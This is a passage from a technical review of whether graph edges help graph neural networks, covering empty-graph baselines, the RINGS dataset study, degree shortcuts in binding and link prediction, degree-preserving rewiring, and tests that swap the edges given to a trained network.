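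If the original and empty graphs give equal accuracy, the graph has done no measurable harm on this test set, but the network may still depend on it heavily and fail on graphs of another shape. As the previous section showed, a network can be accurate on regular graphs while relying on their edges. Testing for this dependence requires changing the graphs given to a trained model.

The same thing happens with node labels. In a variant of Sum, each node's label depended only on that node's own features. The network trained on one graph with 4,000 nodes, and the validation and test graphs had 500 nodes each. Its accuracy again varied with the kind of graph, although the best solution was always to ignore the graph. In real node-classification data, the edges can be useful. On the Arxiv benchmark from the previous section, a network without edges was about 16 percentage points less accurate than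 a GNN.

### Proteins and Enzymes with a matched model

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then repeated the comparison on real data. Their GraphConv network has separate weights for a node's own features (root weights) and its neighbors' features (topological weights), so it becomes a set model when the graph is empty. The versions with and without the graph are therefore properly matched.

On Enzymes, GraphConv reached 58.2% with the original graphs (standard deviation 2.1) and 64.2% without edges (3.0). On Proteins, it reached 73.1% (1.6) and 74.1% (2.5). The Proteins gap is smaller than either standard deviation, so it is too small to show which version did better. The Enzymes result is clearer but still uncertain, because another run without edges averaged 64.1% with a standard deviation of 5.7, and its range within one standard deviation overlaps with that of the original graphs.

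Some of this noise is unavoidable. Enzymes has only 600 proteins, so each part of a tenfold split has 60. If a model is right 60% of the time, its accuracy on 60 proteins varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points. But much of this variation affects both models alike, because some parts of the data are harder than others. It is therefore better to subtract the two accuracies within each split and look at the spread of the differences. One model can be more accurate in nearly every split even when the two models' error bars are wide and overlap.

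The same experiments covered nine other datasets. Removing the edges raised GraphConv's average on DD from 72.5% to 77.5% and lowered it on NCI1 from 76.5% to 72.8%. On the two film-collaboration datasets, IMDB-B and IMDB-M, the difference was less than one point.

### Thirteen datasets in six versions

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest application of the test so far. Its framework, RINGS, evaluates datasets instead of models by replacing either the graph or the node features and measuring how much accuracy changes.

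They trained GAT, GCN and GIN on the original versions of 13 popular graph-classification datasets and on five replacements for each. Three of the replacements change the edges, making the graphs empty, complete or random. The other two keep the edges and replace the features with random numbers or a one-hot identifier, which only distinguishes each node from the others. They tried 64 settings for every combination of architecture and dataset version, tuning 273 models in total.

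For each version, they then kept the architecture with the best average and compared its results over 100 runs with those of the other versions. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any accuracy level, between the fractions of the two models' runs that fell below that level. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they pooled the runs, divided them at random into two new groups and recalculated the statistic, repeating this 10,000 times. They counted a difference as real only if fewer than 1% of the random divisions produced a gap as large, and they tightened this threshold to allow for the many comparisons within each dataset.

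They made these comparisons using both accuracy and AUROC. In a two-class problem, AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The structure counts as informative if the original version beats all three edge replacements on both measures, and the features count as informative if it beats both feature replacements.

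Only COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1 passed on both counts. COLLAB contains networks of co-authors in physics, and MolHIV contains molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. AIDS, DD, Proteins and the Reddit discussion datasets Reddit-B and Reddit-M failed on both. On DD, random graphs gave better results than the real ones. The other five datasets had mixed results, although one of them, a peptide dataset, came close to passing.

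### Reading one result: Enzymes

Enzymes has six equally large classes, so guessing gives an average accuracy of about 17%.

| Version | GAT | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 56.3% | 57.2% |
| Empty graphs | 53.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| Complete graphs | 41.5% | 56.6% | 33.2% |
| Random graphs | 40.6% | 44.8% | 33.8% |
| Node identifiers as features | 41.4% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| Random features | 17.3% | 16.9% | 18.2% |

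With the best architecture in each row, empty graphs perform best, followed by the original and complete graphs, which are statistically indistinguishable, and then random graphs, identifiers and random features. Coupette and colleagues classify the structure as uninformative because the original graphs perform worse than the empty ones, and the features as informative because the original performs better than both feature replacements. The order is nearly the same for AUROC, but the empty graphs' lead is small and disappears under a slightly stricter threshold. Coupette and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using Enzymes as a benchmark.

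Because the best architecture was chosen for each version, the main comparison is between a GIN on the original graphs and a GCN on empty ones, a mismatch that should be avoided. It makes no difference here, because all three architectures improved by 3.5 to 6 points without edges. But a GCN cannot exclude a node's neighbours from its computation, so its improvement shows that the graph hurt its performance, not that training missed a better solution the GCN could have represented on the original graphs.

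The word "uninformative" is also too strong. With identifiers in place of the real features, the networks still classified about 41% of the enzymes correctly, far more than they would have by guessing. That improvement over guessing can only have come from the edges and the number of nodes. All three architectures also did better with the real edges than with random ones. The structure of these proteins evidently correlates with their class, but the networks gained nothing from it once they had the features.

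This can happen in two ways. The structure may be redundant, just as a user's postcode may already reveal most of what their friends would reveal about the user's income. Or the structure may contain new information that these networks cannot extract. Errica and colleagues considered the same two explanations for the ties in their results and suspected the second, because chemists know that structure affects the properties of molecules. Domain knowledge can help rule out the first explanation. The second is harder to test because the outcome depends on the amount of data, the architecture and the tuning.

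### How much the studies agree

The nine datasets that Errica and colleagues used also appear in the other two studies. The table compares results on the four chemical datasets. Each cell gives the average accuracy without edges, then with the original graphs. The second number is for the best of five GNNs in the study by Errica and colleagues, GraphConv in the 2024 study, and the best of three GNNs in RINGS.

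| Dataset | Errica and colleagues | Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | Coupette and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | 65.2 / 59.6 | 64.2 / 58.2 | 61.5 / 57.2 |
| DD | 78.4 / 76.6 | 77.5 / 72.5 | 67.8 / 69.1 |
| Proteins | 75.8 / 73.7 | 74.1 / 73.1 | 60.3 / 60.3 |
| NCI1 | 69.8 / 80.0 | 72.8 / 76.5 | 56.3 / 76.9 |

In all three, the edges lower accuracy on Enzymes by a similar amount and raise it on NCI1. Enzymes is the best-supported real example of a graph that lowers accuracy.

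On Proteins, the RINGS networks were right about 60% of the time with or without edges. About 59% of the proteins in the underlying collection are enzymes, so a model could do almost as well by answering "enzyme" every time. The networks' AUROC was 0.78, which means they usually ranked enzymes above non-enzymes, and the low accuracy probably comes from a badly placed threshold. In other studies, ordinary GNNs have reached 73% accuracy or more on a version of this dataset with fewer features. The conclusion that neither structure nor features matter on Proteins therefore reflects how these networks trained at least as much as the data.

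NCI1 has a similar problem, but in the models trained without edges. The gain from the graph is 21 points in RINGS, but 10 and 4 points in the other two studies, mostly because the empty-graph models in RINGS were so weak. This may be partly because they trained for at most 200 passes through the data, whereas Errica and colleagues allowed their baseline up to 5,000. Giving every version the same tuning budget is fair, but it does not guarantee a good model for each. Before drawing conclusions from an empty-graph model, it is worth checking its accuracy against that of a published set model on the same data.

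Training on complete graphs can also reveal a weak baseline. On MolHIV, GIN had an AUROC of 0.777 with the original graphs, 0.696 with complete graphs and 0.590 with empty graphs. The real edges therefore appear to add 0.19 over empty graphs but 0.08 over complete graphs. The set model in the 2024 study had an AUROC of 0.695 on MolHIV without edges, which supports the smaller figure.

The studies seem to have used different inputs for DD. Errica and colleagues list 89 node labels, while Coupette and colleagues describe the dataset as having no node features. That would explain why removing the edges left the RINGS networks with so much less information to learn from.

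### Significant but small, and small but noisy

With 100 runs for each version, even tiny differences become statistically significant. On MolHIV, the original version is more accurate than every replacement, at 96.8% versus about 96.5%. Networks with random features also reach 96.5%, presumably because so few of the molecules are active that a model can get that score by labeling them all inactive. AUROC is therefore the only useful metric here. The 100 runs also reuse the same graphs in different splits, so the test measures how reliably the difference reappears after retraining on this dataset, not how well the finding would hold for newly collected data.

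Very small datasets have the opposite problem. MUTAG contains 188 molecules, so if a fifth of them are in the test set, each test molecule counts for almost 3 percentage points of accuracy. GIN averaged 76.7% on the original graphs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and 70.7% without edges. When Coupette and colleagues replaced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic with the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic, which is also standard, their verdicts on the structure of MUTAG and IMDB-B both changed from mixed to uninformative. When conclusions depend on the choice of test statistic, that is a reason to collect more data.

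### When the features already contain the graph

Features computed from the edges remain after the edges are deleted. Many social-network datasets have no node features, so researchers commonly use each node's degree instead. The empty-graph model then receives a summary of the original structure.

Errica and colleagues measured how much this matters, by giving the nodes either a constant feature or their degree. The table gives average accuracies.

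| Dataset | Set model, constant | Set model, degree | GIN, constant | GIN, degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B | 50.7% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| IMDB-M | 36.1% | 49.1% | 42.2% | 48.5% |
| Reddit-B | 72.1% | 82.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% |
| Reddit-5k | 35.1% | 52.2% | 53.8% | 56.1% |
| COLLAB | 55.0% | 70.2% | 75.9% | 75.6% |

On IMDB-B, GIN leads the set model by 16 points with constant features and by 0.4 points with degrees. The two classes are equally likely, and the set model's accuracy was at chance until it received the degrees. Degrees are computed from the edges, so nearly everything the set model learned came from the graph. Running only the comparison with degrees would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the graph is useless.

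A constant node feature still carries information about the graph, because summing it over all the nodes gives the number of nodes. That number alone was enough for 72.1% accuracy on Reddit-B.

This changes how to read the RINGS results on social networks, where Coupette and colleagues also used degrees as features. They classify the structure of Reddit-B as uninformative, mainly because the GNNs did better on random graphs than on the real ones. But the nodes in the random graphs kept their original degrees as features. Reddit-B contains only structure, so anything a GNN learns from it must come from structure. Their classification can only mean that, for these three architectures, the original edges were no better than random ones once the degrees were available.

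Molecular datasets can have the same leak in a less obvious form. One of the nine atom features in MolHIV is chirality, which describes how an atom's neighbours are arranged around it. A strict version of the test would exclude every feature that depends on the edges, or at least include results with and without those features.

### A measure that uses no labels

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the result depends on the models used. Coupette and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, mode complementarity, which needs neither training nor labels. It measures whether nodes that are close together in the graph also have similar features.

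For each graph, the measure compares the distance between every two nodes in the graph with the distance between their features. Each set of distances is divided by its largest value, and the measure is the average absolute difference between the two sets. It is 0 if they agree exactly and can be at most 1. The researchers use a graph distance based on how a quantity would spread along the edges, but counting steps is simpler and is enough to illustrate the measure on the path A–B–C from the first section, with features 2, −3 and 2.

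| Pair | Steps apart | Scaled | Feature difference | Scaled | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.67, which is fairly high, because the two ends are far apart in the graph but have identical features.

A related measure, mode diversity, is computed from the structure or the features alone. If m is the average scaled distance between nodes, the diversity is 1 − |1 − 2m|. It is 0 when all the nodes are equally far apart, so the distances can't be used to distinguish them, and 1 when m is one half.

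On COLLAB, these measures contradict the results from retraining. It was one of the three datasets where both structure and features mattered, but its diversity is low, at 0.30 for structure and 0.27 for features. Each of its graphs consists of one physicist and that person's co-authors, so no two people are more than two steps apart, and the features are again just degrees. Coupette and colleagues recommend dropping COLLAB as a benchmark for this reason. They suggest finding new tasks for Reddit-B and Reddit-M, which have high diversity but poor results from retraining.

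The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because the measures serve different purposes. Low diversity is a good reason not to rank new architectures on COLLAB, but someone who wants to predict a physicist's field should keep the edges, since a GCN was right 82.7% of the time with them and 75.3% without. A measure that ignores the labels cannot show whether a graph helps predict them. For example, random numbers attached to the nodes would usually complement the graph by this definition, but they would be useless as features.

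### Set models as a standard baseline

The 2024 study ends by recommending that models always be tested on empty graphs as well. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues go further in *Position*, asking that every graph-learning benchmark come with results from well-tuned models that receive either only the set of node features or a graph built purely from the similarity of those features. They also want people who propose a benchmark to explain why they expect its edges to help with the task.

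To support this, they ran a version of the replacement test on three molecular datasets. They replaced the chemical bonds with Cayley graphs, which come from group theory and are unrelated to the molecule. All nodes in a Cayley graph have the same degree, and in the family used here any node can reach any other in a few steps. They report that the Cayley graph matched or beat the real one in five of nine comparisons, which covered three architectures on each dataset.

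That count includes near-ties within the error bars. The average was higher with the Cayley graph in three of the nine comparisons, and each average covers only three runs. On one dataset, GIN's AUROC with the Cayley graph was 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which is consistent with guessing. On MolHIV, where results varied less between runs, GIN had an AUROC of 0.697 with the real bonds and 0.686 with the Cayley graph. This near-tie may only mean that this GIN had not learned to use the bonds, since GIN reached about 0.77 with them in both RINGS and the 2024 study.

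The same paper also reports a case where removing the graph lowers accuracy to that of an untrained network. On MalNet-Tiny, a dataset of function-call graphs from software, a message-passing network trained on several tasks at once classified 83.2% of the test graphs correctly, while the version that ignored the edges classified 20.0% correctly. These figures come from a single run, but the 63-point gap leaves little doubt that ignoring the edges reduced accuracy.

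## Checking whether simple structural counts predict the labels

Retraining without the edges shows whether a network gains from them, but not whether the structure could predict the labels without any node features. To test this, one can train a simple classifier on a few structural counts, such as the number of nodes, the number of edges and the average degree, using the same training and test data as the GNN. If the classifier is clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common class, the data contain a structural pattern that a GNN could also use.

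The best approach is to start with a single count and add others one at a time. If the number of nodes alone predicts the label fairly well, as it does on Reddit-B, the first step in removing that pattern is to balance the sizes of the graphs. A good score from these counts does not prove that a particular GNN uses the pattern, or that using it would be a mistake.

### Degree statistics and a random forest

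When each graph has one label, a common set of counts is the local degree profile, which Cai and Wang proposed in 2018. It describes each node by five numbers: its own degree, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its neighbours' degrees. In the path A–B–C, the middle node gets 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, and each end gets 1, 2, 2, 2, 0. Histograms of the five numbers over all the nodes form a fixed-length list that any standard classifier can use.

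In *Strengthening structural baselines for graph classification using Local Topological Profile*, Adamczyk and Czech (2023) gave these lists to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They used the nine datasets and the test splits of Errica and colleagues, so their results can be compared with those of the earlier GNNs and set models. The table shows average accuracies on the chemical datasets.

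| Dataset | Degree profile only | Node features only | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 76.0% | 78.4% | 75.3% |
| Proteins | 70.6% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| Enzymes | 37.4% | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| NCI1 | 77.2% | 69.8% | 80.0% |

On DD, a model can match GIN's accuracy using either the degrees alone or the features alone, so we can't tell from GIN's score which it uses. On Enzymes, predicting from the degrees is more than twice as accurate as guessing, which agrees with the RINGS results. On NCI1, degree statistics, which don't identify any atoms, predict the labels better than a list of the atoms without their bonds. GIN is less than 3 points more accurate than the degree statistics, so most of its accuracy on NCI1 could come from degrees.

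The degree profile and GIN were within about half a point of each other on four of the five social-network datasets, but GIN led by 4 points on the fifth, Reddit-5k. Part of the signal on IMDB-B seems to be graph size. When Adamczyk and Czech divided all degrees by the largest degree in the same graph, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9%. Each IMDB-B graph is the network around one actor, who is linked to everyone else in it, so the largest degree depends on the number of people in the graph, and dividing by it removes that information.

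A GNN may not learn all the available structure. With three more measures that describe individual edges, the random forest reached 79.4% on COLLAB, compared with 75.6% for GIN. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their default settings after comparing results on the same nine datasets.

### Predicting binding from the number of records

In link prediction, the model predicts whether an edge exists between two nodes. The training labels are edges and non-edges, so a node's degree summarizes the labels of the pairs that include it.

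Suppose a database contains 100 tested molecules for each of two proteins. Protein A binds 90 of its molecules and protein B binds 10. If new records follow the same proportions, a rule that predicts "binds" for every molecule paired with A and "does not bind" for every molecule paired with B will be right 90% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.90. The rule uses no chemical information. For a protein with no records, it can only give every molecule the same score, which yields an AUROC of 0.5.

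In *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in BindingDB, a public database of binding measurements. Their network joined 1,391 proteins to 10,416 ligands, the small molecules that may bind to them. For each node they calculated the degree ratio, the fraction of its records that are positive, which would be 0.9 for protein A and 0.1 for protein B. About 92% of the ligands and 52% of the proteins had only positive or only negative records. Nodes with more records also tended to bind more strongly.

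They then tested DeepPurpose, a deep learning model that predicts binding from the ligand's chemical structure, written as text, and the protein's amino acid sequence. As a baseline, they used a configuration model, which calculates the probability of binding only from the numbers of positive and negative records at the two nodes. The table gives the AUROC of both.

| Test | DeepPurpose | Degrees only |
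|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Protein and ligand both in the training data | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| New protein and new ligand | 0.61 | 0.50 |

With a new protein, the baseline can still use the ligand's record, so its score falls only slightly in the third row. When the protein and ligand are both new, it has no information.

Two further results support the view that the two models work in the same way, which equal scores alone do not prove. DeepPurpose's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the proteins' degree ratios. And when Chatterjee and colleagues shuffled the chemical structures among the ligands and the sequences among the proteins, but kept each node's binding records in place, DeepPurpose's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. It could evidently use each structure or sequence just to identify the node,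 and memorize how often that node binds. The researchers conclude that DeepPurpose disregards the molecules' features. That may be slightly too strong, since it scored 0.61 on pairs where both the ligand and the protein were new, although this score varied a lot between runs.

DeepPurpose is not a GNN and does not take the interaction network as input. It learned the degrees from the labels, so comparing it with an empty-graph model would not have revealed the problem. A GNN that runs on the network can learn the degrees in the same way, and it can also get them directly from its neighbour sums.

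### The AI-Bind repair

AI-Bind, the method that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, changes both the training data and the way the model represents molecules.

To balance the records, the researchers looked for protein–ligand pairs that are far apart in the network of known binders. Pairs more than seven steps apart had, on average, measured binding too weak to count as binding, so the researchers added pairs exactly seven steps apart as negative examples. They then dropped every node that still had only positive or only negative examples. To rely less on scarce binding data, they trained a small feed-forward network to predict binding from representations learned without binding labels from 19.9 million compounds and about 547,000 proteins.

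On new proteins paired with new ligands, this model had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose trained on the same rebalanced data and 0.50 for the configuration model. DeepPurpose had scored 0.61 on the original data, so the pre-training probably contributed more than the new negatives did, although the test pairs also changed.

Some of the test labels behind the 0.75 score come from the network's structure, because the researchers combined pairs that experiments had shown not to bind with pairs at least 11 steps apart in the network. A model could do well on the distant pairs by learning which chemical families are far apart. The rebalancing also did not remove the shortcut from easier tests, where the ligand was in the training data and the configuration model still did about as well as the neural networks.

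### How sampled non-edges favour hubs

Databases such as BindingDB record pairs that don't bind as well as pairs that do, but most networks contain only edges, so researchers must choose the non-edges. The usual benchmark hides some edges and tests whether a model can distinguish them from randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this procedure strongly favours models that rely on degree.

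This is because a random edge is more likely to end at a node with many edges, while a random choice of nodes is equally likely to pick any node. Suppose a network has 100 hubs with 45 edges each and 900 ordinary nodes with 5 edges each. The hubs make up only a tenth of the nodes but have half of all edge ends.

| Pair | Share of hidden edges | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two hubs | 25% | 1% |
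| One hub | 50% | 18% |
| No hub | 25% | 81% |

The preferential attachment score is the product of the two nodes' degrees. In this example its AUROC is about 0.80, although the network has no pattern apart from its degrees.

On 90 networks, most of them real, Aiyappa and colleagues found that this score had an average AUROC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods, which included GNNs. The published version extended the comparison to 27 models and 95 networks. An online summary of *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* reports an AUROC of 0.94 for the score on a large citation network and 0.99 on a network of drug interactions. Where degrees varied most, the score beat BUDDY, an advanced model that also uses neighbourhoods and the distances between nodes.

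The proposed correction changes only how the non-edges are chosen. It draws pairs of nodes from a list that contains each node once per edge, so a hub with 45 edges appears 45 times. Hidden edges and non-edges then involve hubs about equally often. In the example, the AUROC of the degree score falls to nearly 0.5. On the 90 networks, it fell to 0.54, the lowest AUROC of the 26 methods.

Some evidence suggests that the corrected benchmark is more useful in practice. The researchers also had each model recommend the most likely new connections for a given node, as a social network does when it suggests friends. On about 70% of the networks, more than 60% of the top models on the standard benchmark were not among the best at recommending connections. The corrected benchmark's rankings agreed with the recommendation results more often. GNNs trained with the corrected non-edges also got better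 at finding communities, which are groups of densely connected nodes. Reliance on degree matters for people too. In *Networked Inequality*, Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024) warn of a "rich get richer" effect when GNNs recommend papers, collaborators or friends.

The standard benchmark still measures something real, because degrees help predict whether two randomly chosen nodes share an edge. In the example, two hubs have about a 22% chance of sharing an edge, while two ordinary nodes have about a 0.3% chance. The corrected benchmark measures how well a model can predict which nodes share an edge when their degrees don't help. The researchers say that the correction removes only the artificial advantage, and that degree scores still do well where degree affects which edges form. That is true if hubs connect to one another more often than their degrees alone would imply. But in the example,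 only degrees affect where the edges go, and the correction removes nearly all of their predictive value.

A more recent method chooses non-edges in almost the opposite way. *Topology-driven negative sampling enhances generalizability in protein–protein interaction prediction* (Chatterjee, Ravandi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model using only degrees reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the human protein interaction network. For negative examples, the method takes the 10 million pairs that this model ranked lowest and keeps those with no three-step path between the two proteins. These pairs mostly involve proteins with few known interactions, so the degrees of known proteins would separate positives from negatives even more easily.

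They guard against this by putting the proteins into separate groups for training, validation and testing, so that a model never sees a test protein's interactions during training. But a model may still be able to infer a protein's degree from its sequence. They report that the proteins in their negative pairs tend to be evolutionarily young, which they regard as biologically meaningful, but a model might therefore learn to recognise young proteins instead of learning which proteins interact. A baseline trained to predict how often a protein interacts, using only that protein's sequence, could be evaluated on the same test pairs to check for this.

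### Rewiring that keeps every degree

Degree-preserving rewiring changes which nodes share an edge without changing any node's degree. Each step picks two edges, a–b and c–d, and replaces them with a–d and c–b, unless one of the new edges already exists or would join a node to itself. The procedure repeats this step many times. For example, in a ring of six nodes numbered in order, replacing the edges 3–4 and 6–1 with 3–1 and 6–4 produces two separate triangles, and all six nodes still have degree 2.

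Rewiring preserves the number of nodes and edges, as well as each node's features and degree. It generally does not preserve rings, clusters, distances, or any tendency of similar nodes to share an edge beyond what their degrees explain. It preserves the local degree profile only in part, because each node keeps its own degree but gets new neighbours with different degrees. Some graphs, such as stars, cannot be rewired because there is no other graph in which each node has the degree it has now.

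For graph classification, the rewired graphs can serve as a fifth version of the dataset in the previous section's retraining test. The random graphs in that test have about as many edges as the originals but different degrees. If a network does equally well on the original and rewired graphs but worse on the random ones, its gain from the structure probably comes from the degrees.

In link prediction, this test rewires the training edges, which are the labels, and leaves the test edges unchanged. *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett et al., 2024) applies it to models that predict from two amino acid sequences whether the proteins interact. Rewiring makes most of the positive training examples biologically meaningless, but each protein still appears in the same number of them. A model that learns which sequences fit together should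 then fail on the real test pairs, while one that learns which proteins interact often should lose little accuracy.

They tested six deep learning methods on seven datasets. According to *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction* (2025), rewiring did not affect the methods' performance. In a separate test, they split the data so that training and test proteins had dissimilar sequences, and all the models did no better than guessing. One of these methods had reached 97% accuracy on a widely used yeast dataset with a random split.

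Rewiring can also provide a baseline for individual predictions. After rewiring a network many times, the fraction of rewired networks in which two nodes have an edge estimates how likely that edge is from degrees alone. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (2024) provides software for this and recommends this probability over other degree-based scores. If a predicted protein interaction is already likely by this measure, the prediction provides little information about those two proteins in particular.

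### When degree is a real cause

A structure-only baseline can score well because the label does depend on the structure. In Reddit-B, each graph is an online discussion, and the task is to tell question-and-answer communities from general discussion. If a few people answer many of the questions in a question-and-answer community, their nodes will have very high degrees. The degree profile's 89.6% accuracy on this dataset may therefore reflect a real difference between the two types of community.

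Knowing how the edges were recorded helps in judging whether degree is a cause. In BindingDB, a protein's degree depends partly on how many experiments people chose to run and report, so it could have been different for the same protein. But some proteins also bind an unusually wide range of molecules. If researchers had tested every molecule against both A and B, the difference between 90% and 10% would reflect the proteins themselves and be a sound reason to expect more binding from A, but it still would not help to decide which of A's molecules bind.

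The right split depends on how people will use the model. If they want to fill gaps in the records of known proteins, a test on known proteins is appropriate, and the configuration model may be good enough. If they want predictions for new proteins and new ligands, the test proteins and ligands must both be absent from the training data. For interactions between proteins, Bernett and colleagues built a benchmark that controls for both problems they had found. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* reports that the benchmark balances positive and negative pairs by degree and that its training and test proteins have dissimilar sequences.

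For whole graphs, a comparable check is to test the model on data from a source not used in training, such as another laboratory. If the suspected shortcut is graph size, the simplest check is to measure accuracy separately for each number of nodes. Among graphs of the same size, a model that relies only on size will do no better than guessing.

Low accuracy from a structure-only baseline does not rule out harm from the graph structure either. In the Sum task, such a baseline could do no better than chance, yet the edges still made the GNN less accurate. Simple counts can also miss a specific pattern, such as a small group of nodes joined in a particular way, that correlates with the label in the training data.

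## Changing the graphs given to a trained model

A structure-only baseline shows what a network could have learned from the edges. We can test whether a particular trained network uses them by keeping its weights fixed, giving it the same nodes with different edges, and checking whether its predictions change. Only the edges differ between the two runs, so any change comes from them.

### The procedure

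1. Train the network as usual. Then freeze its weights and switch off anything random, such as dropout, which disables some units at random during training.
2. Choose a set of test graphs and keep all their nodes and node features.
3. Replace the edges with those of an empty graph, regular graphs of several degrees, random graphs G(n,p) and stars. Draw several random graphs for each set of nodes, and try different nodes as the centre of the star.
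4. For each kind of graph, record the accuracy and the share of predictions that differ from those on the original graphs.

Comparing accuracy alone can miss changes in individual predictions. If a network is right on 90 of 100 graphs both before and after the swap, up to 20 predictions may have changed, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

If changing a graph's edges changes even one prediction, the network uses the edges, whether or not the label is graph-less. But when the label may depend on the edges, the change in prediction may be correct.

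The test examines the function that the network has learned, while the comparison with an empty-graph model measures the harm in ordinary use. A network that fails on star graphs may still work well for someone whose graphs are all regular.

Graphs without edges may also differ from the training data, so a trained network can do badly on them even if the task doesn't need the edges. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a method for evaluating explanations, deals with this by fine-tuning the network on graphs with edges removed. On four real datasets, accuracy held up well even after removing the edges that explanation methods ranked as most important. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result doesn't show how much the original network used those edges. With a graph-less label, this correction is unnecessary, because unfamiliar edges don't affect a network that doesn't use edges.

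### From regular graphs to stars

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved two theorems about this kind of change for a one-layer linear GNN trained by gradient descent on unlimited data with a graph-less label. They showed that the test error can be at least 1/4 even when the training and test distributions have the same distribution of node features. They also showed that a network trained on regular graphs of one degree makes no errors on regular graphs of any other degree.

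Both follow from the alignment of the weights, w₂ = rw₁, after training on r-regular graphs. On any test graph, the output is then

f = w₁·(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ), where aᵢ = 1 + rdᵢ

The correct label is the sign of w₁·(x₁ + … + xₙ), since the network has learned to classify the training graphs perfectly. Its errors therefore come only from differences among the node weights aᵢ.

If a network is trained on r-regular graphs and then given a regular graph of degree r′, every node has the weight 1 + rr′. This weight is positive, so the output has the correct sign. For a network trained on 5-regular graphs, the weight is 26 on the training graphs and 51 on 10-regular graphs.

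This guarantee depends on which solution gradient descent finds. In the earlier example with one feature per node, the data required w₁ + 5w₂ = 26. The weights w₁ = 76 and w₂ = −10 also satisfy that equation, but on 10-regular graphs they give w₁ + 10w₂ = 76 − 100 = −24, so every prediction would flip.

An empty graph is a regular graph of degree zero, in which every node has weight 1. Deleting all the edges therefore changes none of this network's predictions, although 25/26 of its output on the training graphs came through the edges. Someone who ran only this version of the test would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the graph. The raw outputs, which shrink to 1/26 of their former size, and the predictions on irregular graphs would both reveal the mistake.

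In the paper's appendix, the proof that extrapolation can fail uses a network trained on regular graphs and tested on stars with a random node at the centre. Each node has one feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The centre has weight 1 + r(n−1), and every other node has weight 1 + r. As the number of nodes, n, grows, the centre comes to determine the sign of the output. But it contributes only one of the n terms in the true sum, so its correlation with that sum falls to zero. In the limit, the prediction is no better than chance, with an error of 1/2, above the 1/4 in the theorem.

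The main text instead describes a test distribution that puts weight on isolated nodes, which a star does not have. That construction could also work, because the network gives isolated nodes much less weight than the others. If half the nodes are isolated and the rest all have the same high degree, the network in effect sums only half the features, and the error approaches 1/4. The appendix proves only the version with stars.

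### The case of 20 nodes

The proof concerns very large graphs, but a short calculation gives the error for any size. Suppose the network trained on 5-regular graphs and the test graph is a star with 20 nodes. The centre's features get a weight of 1 + 5 × 19 = 96, and each leaf's features get a weight of 1 + 5 = 6. If the features are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the correlation between the output and the true sum is

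ρ = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / √(n(a₁² + … + aₙ²)) = 210 / √(20 × 9,900) ≈ 0.47

If the features are also normally distributed, the two signs agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 66%. The number of features per node doesn't matter, because each node contributes only the single number w₁·xᵢ to the output. The predicted accuracy falls to 57% with 100 nodes and 52% with 1,000, and approaches 50% as n grows. The error already exceeds 1/4 on a star with eight nodes.

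On random graphs with 20 nodes and p = 0.5, the weights are much more even, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of about 10, so the correlation is 0.98 and the predicted accuracy is about 93%.

### The reported accuracies are higher

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues ran this experiment with a one-layer linear GNN and a readout, trained on 5-regular graphs with 20 nodes. Each test set had 100 graphs, also with 20 nodes. The test sets had the same node features and differed only in their edges. In the table, m is the number of edges added with each new node in a preferential-attachment graph. The last column gives the predicted accuracy from the calculation above; the values for preferential attachment are rough estimates.

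| Test graphs | Reported accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, degree 10 or 15 | 100% | 100% |
| G(n,p), p = 0.2 | 100% | 88% |
| G(n,p), p = 0.5 | 100% | 93% |
| G(n,p), p = 0.8 | 100% | 97% |
| Preferential attachment, m = 3 | 98.0% | 85% |
| Preferential attachment, m = 15 | 93.2% | 80% |
| Star | 75.9% | 66% |

Because the network predicted correctly on every regular graph, its errors on other graphs must be predictions that changed when the edges changed. On star graphs, about 24% of predictions changed. The network clearly uses the graph, even though the labels do not depend on it.

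The order of the results also matches the calculation, but the reported accuracies are higher than calculated on every kind of irregular graph. Chance might explain the gap on stars, which is about two standard errors with 100 graphs. It can't explain the gap on random graphs, because a network with a true accuracy of 88% would classify all 100 correctly about twice in a million tries.

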